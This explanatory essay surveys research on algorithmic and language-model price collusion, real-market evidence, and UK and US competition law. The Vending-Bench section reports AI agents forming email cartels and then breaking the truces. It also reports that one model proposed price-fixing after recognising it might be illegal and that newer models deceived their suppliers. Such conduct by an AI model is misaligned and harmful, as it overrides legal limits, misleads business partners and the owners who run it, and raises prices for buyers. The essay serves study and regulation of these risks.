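The learning rate, α, sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 20, the profit is 3, the best estimate in the new situation is 20, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The new estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (3 + 19) = 20.2. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

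The pricing programs learned to charge more than competing sellers would, even though nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but didn't disappear.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this. If they set a price once an hour, half a million periods would take 57 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to predict how its real rivals behave. So for some time many economists doubted that programs could learn this in a real market.

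### Language models that nobody told to collude

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last updated August 2026) repeats the experiment with language models instead of Q-learning, partly because a language model doesn't have to learn from nothing. It has already been trained on a great deal of text about business.

In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. The products were similar but not identical, so a seller with a slightly higher price kept some customers. After each period, the agents saw both prices and their own sales and profits. They also wrote down plans and insights, which they read in the next period. They had instructions to maximise long-run profit, but nobody told them how customers respond to prices or that the rival was a program.

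Each unit cost 1 to make. Two sellers that each choose the best price for a single period would charge 1.47 and earn about 22 each. At the monopoly price of 1.92, each would earn about 34. Under the experiment's demand formula, a seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 while its rival did nothing would earn about 41 and leave the rival with 20. The sellers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. If a price cut were punished permanently, a discount factor of about 0.39 would be enough to keep both at the monopoly price.

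Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases the quantity sold. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the maximum possible.

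This was not because only one version told the agent that low prices attract customers. Fish and colleagues asked agents with each version whether undercutting increases sales, and every answer was yes.

| Agents or benchmark | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, wording about undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, the same but told to prefer early profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
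| GPT-5.2, wording about profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

As the third row shows, instructing the agents to prefer early profits had almost no effect on prices. In theory, it should have lowered them, because a seller that cares less about the future has more reason to undercut its rivals. The agents' plans instead mentioned price wars more often, possibly because the instruction drew attention to the future.

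The fourth row comes from February 2026, when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Its prices went 71% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but its profits went only 43% of the way. The median price was lower than the average and the median profit was higher, so in a few runs the sellers probably set prices so high that they reduced their own profits. The tendency to price above the competitive level remained after two years of progress, though OpenAI has released newer models since.

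### Do the agents fear a price war?

Fish and colleagues then searched the agents' plans for a reason. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a model's writing doesn't always reflect what drives its choices, so they tested whether such sentences affect prices.

Researchers reset each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set a price. The price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. Both replacements also erased the agent's notes, which could have affected the price, but this can't explain the opposite effects, so the content of the plan does seem to matter. Still, both effects were small compared with the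 gap between competitive and monopoly prices.

The agents also punished price cuts only weakly. With the wording about profitability, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. The response would grow to about 2 cents if the lower price lasted. A seller that understood this could undercut its rival and lose little. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different wordings, the one whose wording mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more, though both still charged more than the competitive price. These agents can therefore sustain high prices when paired with similar agents, but a more aggressive seller can take advantage of them.

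A seller who doesn't want to collude might not find out that their pricing agent is colluding. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead them into a cartel, it answered no. Collusion between bidding agents could also affect people who sell at auction. In auctions between two agents, the bidders kept about 11.5% of the item's value as profit when their instructions mentioned that lower bids cost less, and almost nothing when the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

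Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, found similar results with a different set-up. In their simulations, run in English and Portuguese, two sellers' agents settled on prices above the competitive level. The language influenced the outcome, and letting the agents communicate strengthened the effect.

### Sellers that use the same model

Rival shops may well ask the same language model what to charge, though they wouldn't normally ask the same employee. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses what could happen if the developer then retrains the model on the results.

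Suppose two shops each charge a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns, for example, 3. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If the prices differ, the cheaper shop earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Each shop therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges.

Now suppose the model leans towards a high price on half of all days, and the recommendation each shop gets matches that day's lean 90% of the time. When one shop gets a high price, the other does too 82% of the time. A high recommendation earns 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 2.73 on average, and a low one earns 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 3.5 = 2.27. If the developer rewards the model for recommendations that earned more, the model will recommend high prices more often. High prices seem more profitable only because the other shop usually has a high price at the same time.

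If each answer matches the lean only 60% of the time, the two shops get the same recommendation 52% of the time. Low recommendations then earn 2.72 and high ones 2.28, so retraining pushes prices down. In this example, retraining pushes prices up once answers match the lean more than about 79% of the time.

Cao and Hu prove that there is such a threshold. Below it, the model ends up recommending competitive prices whatever its initial preference. Above it, either high or low prices can last, depending on that preference. Firms often set a model to answer as consistently as possible, because random prices annoy customers and are hard to explain, but doing so moves them above the threshold. A later version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, applies the argument to any AI model that competing sellers share.

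The argument depends on the developer collecting the shops' results and using them in training. A developer might not do this, and the queries in Fish and colleagues' experiment never entered any model's training data. But a shared model could help a cartel even without retraining. In the earlier example of ten sellers, there was only a 63% chance that the other nine would all keep to the high price, because each decided independently. If one model decides for all nine, the chance could be close to 95%. Different models also tend to make the same errors, so sellers might not need to share a model to get this benefit.

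*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related incentive in a model of firms that set a separate price for each customer. The more closely the firms' predictions agree, the worse off customers are. As customers become more sensitive to price, a firm has more reason to choose a less accurate algorithm that agrees with its rival's.

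### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a study of German petrol stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in about 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden shifts in a station's pricing, such as in how often it changed prices and how quickly it responded to rivals.

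Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. Cao and Hu give the increase as 28%. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add about 2 cents, or just over €1 for a 50-litre tank. Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins when they adopted the software. This suggests that the software changed how stations competed and didn't simply make them better at pricing.

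The study's evidence is still indirect. Two neighbouring stations might have adopted software at the same time for a reason that also affected margins, and the researchers had to guess which stations had adopted it. They also couldn't see whether the programs had learned to collude or whether station owners had chosen settings that follow a rival's price. The software was much older than today's language models. But the study used actual prices, and it agrees with the simulations that one station's algorithm has little effect unless its rival has one too.

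Businesses have started to use language models for pricing, though it is too early for a similar study. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta and several other airlines have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and so has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods.

### People can be better at it than algorithms

People collude more than algorithms in the simplest setting, contrary to what the argument that human limits protect buyers implies. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is like a market with only two prices. A player earned 50 for betraying a cooperator, 12 for being betrayed and 25 when both defected. The researchers combined three payoffs for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors between 0.5 and 0.95.

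People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve combinations, and significantly more in eight. When both the reward and the discount factor were low, some people cooperated but the programs never did. Some programs settled on a rule that cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. When two programs with this rule play each other, they cooperate every other round.

The result depends on how the researchers set up the programs. When the programs were set to try random moves more often, they cooperated more than people did if both the reward and the discount factor were very high. Those are also the conditions in which a cartel is most profitable. The game had two players who saw each other's moves perfectly, and people collude best under those conditions. It can't show whether algorithms would also collude less than people in a market with many sellers or secret discounts.

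Bichler and colleagues found that many standard learning programs compete strongly on price when the cheapest seller gets every customer. They ran 28 pairings of seven programs for ten million periods, and 25 ended near the competitive price. One exception was the program UCB paired with itself, which kept prices near the maximum.

Whether language models kept prices high in this market depended on how the researchers used them. Two models could keep prices high when each saw the full list of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every period. Two models moved towards the competitive price when each saw a summary of past results and only occasionally chose the probability of each price for the periods that followed. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much the summary mattered. But an owner who gives an agent a shorter record to save money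 might unintentionally help customers too.

### More sellers, and different ones

The formula implies that agents that notice a price cut within a day could sustain a cartel of thousands of sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, however, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) found that five sellers were too many. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied the number of sellers and how similar they were. An agent was "patient" if its instructions were to maximise profit over a long period.

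| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

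The increase from two sellers to three is less surprising because the competitive price usually falls when a seller joins, which leaves more room for prices to rise above it. With four or five sellers, coordination was slower and less stable. So these agents managed to coordinate in groups of three, but they also had difficulty in larger groups, where people fail to coordinate.

Differences between sellers mostly lowered prices, except when two models differed in size. In that case, the larger model tended to lead and the smaller one followed. Real competitors differ in many ways at once, so experiments with identical agents probably overstate the danger. But competitors could become more alike if most firms buy their agents from the same few developers.

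### Agents that agree and then cheat

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which models operate competing vending machines for a year and can email each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel with its rivals. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that its successor, Opus 4.8, still joined cartels, but less often.

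In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks on a simulated street in San Francisco. They bought the drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might break US law, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

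These models evidently had no trouble agreeing on a price, which is the step the formula leaves out. They did it by email, as people in a cartel would. But they failed to keep to the price, although keeping to it should be easy for three sellers who notice a price cut within a day.

The rules of the simulation may explain this. According to TechRepublic, each model's task was to make more money than the others. If a cartel raises everyone's profit by $1,000, nobody gets ahead, so a model whose only goal is to win has no reason to keep the agreement. A real shop benefits from another $1,000 even if its rival earns the same. The simulated year also had a fixed end. The broken agreements in this game are therefore weak evidence that agents would break agreements in a real market.

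In September, the newer models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, although all three deceived their suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). They competed with one another in only four games. The change between July and September could easily reverse in the next generation, as an earlier one did. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the behaviour of earlier models.

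### Cartels that need secrets

Better information can also break up a cartel whose members care only about profit. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky tried to explain why some real cartels hid their members' sales from one another. Information about rivals helps members detect cheating, but it also shows them when cheating would pay best.

Suppose two firms agree to stay out of each other's regions. If neither can see the other's sales, each can weigh only the average gain from breaking the agreement, which may be too small to make breaking it worthwhile. But if a firm's agent can watch the other's sales as they happen, it can wait for a month when demand in the other's region is unusually high and enter then.

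The supplier who looked at every outside offer had the same problem, except that here customers benefit from it. So an agent that sees everything could make a cartel less stable. But sellers could also let a shared program collect their data and report only whether someone had cheated. They could then detect cheating without the temptation that comes from seeing everyone's data, and pricing programs that can read each other's code might not even need the shared program.

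### A law for people who have to talk

Competition law generally doesn't forbid high prices as such. In the UK, the main prohibition applies to agreements or "concerted practices" between firms. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and match prices usually break no law. One reason is that a court can order firms to stop meeting in secret, but can hardly order a station to ignore the price across the road.

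This gap mattered less when only people set prices. Without talking, groups of more than two or three sellers seldom managed to settle on a high price and trust each other, so a ban on talking prevented many cartels. Regulators could also block mergers that would leave very few sellers in a market. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment reached high prices without exchanging messages, and their owners would not have agreed to anything. If similar agents can do the same in markets with three or four sellers, current law will protect buyers in fewer markets.

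An ordinary cartel is still illegal when it uses algorithms. In 2016 the CMA found that two online sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used software to carry out the agreement. UK law also covers firms that pass confidential information to each other through a shared pricing service. If agents reach high prices separately, the CMA may be able to remedy the problem through a market investigation without showing that the firms had any common understanding.

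The CMA has recently extended its leniency policy to firms that confess to sharing sensitive information through an algorithm, and it uses AI to screen markets for signs of collusion. It advises firms that use language models for pricing to test how the models respond to different wordings and to include explicit instructions against collusion. The experiments give this advice some support, since wording greatly affected prices. They also suggest that a firm can't assume an instruction works until it has tested it, because the instruction to prefer early profits should have lowered prices but didn't.

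US law is less settled. In the Gibson case, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels could ignore its recommendations but usually followed them. Hovenkamp argues in *algorithmic price fixing* that the court was wrong. US officials have warned firms not to expect leniency just because a program set the price. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report.

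Two states passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's took effect in January 2026. It forbids using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier to get a lawsuit past its first stage. Hovenkamp thinks the law would have changed the result of the Gibson case. That is debatable, because the hotels were free to reject the recommendations and a plaintiff would still have to prove coercion or a conspiracy.

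New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only rented homes. It targets software that combines data from several landlords to recommend rents, and it can treat landlords who use such software as colluding even if they never spoke to each other. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, challenged the law in court in November 2025 as a restriction on free speech.

Both laws mainly cover shared programs that connect competitors. Neither clearly applies to two shops whose separate agents read each other's public prices and independently decide not to start a price war. A law against that would have to define how high a price is too high, or restrict what an agent may look at. A ban on reading rivals' prices would make collusion harder, but it would also stop an agent from responding to a rival's price cut with its own.

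Regulators could instead test the agents before they set real prices. Fish and colleagues reran agents thousands of times with one sentence of their instructions changed, which nobody can do with a human sales manager. Regulators could put copies of several firms' agents in a simulated market and measure whether prices stay above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues warn that examining the model and its instructions isn't enough, because the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on what data it sees and how often it sets a price. The test would therefore have to copy each firm's whole set-up and include its actual rivals, and regulators would have to repeat it whenever one of the firms changed its agent.
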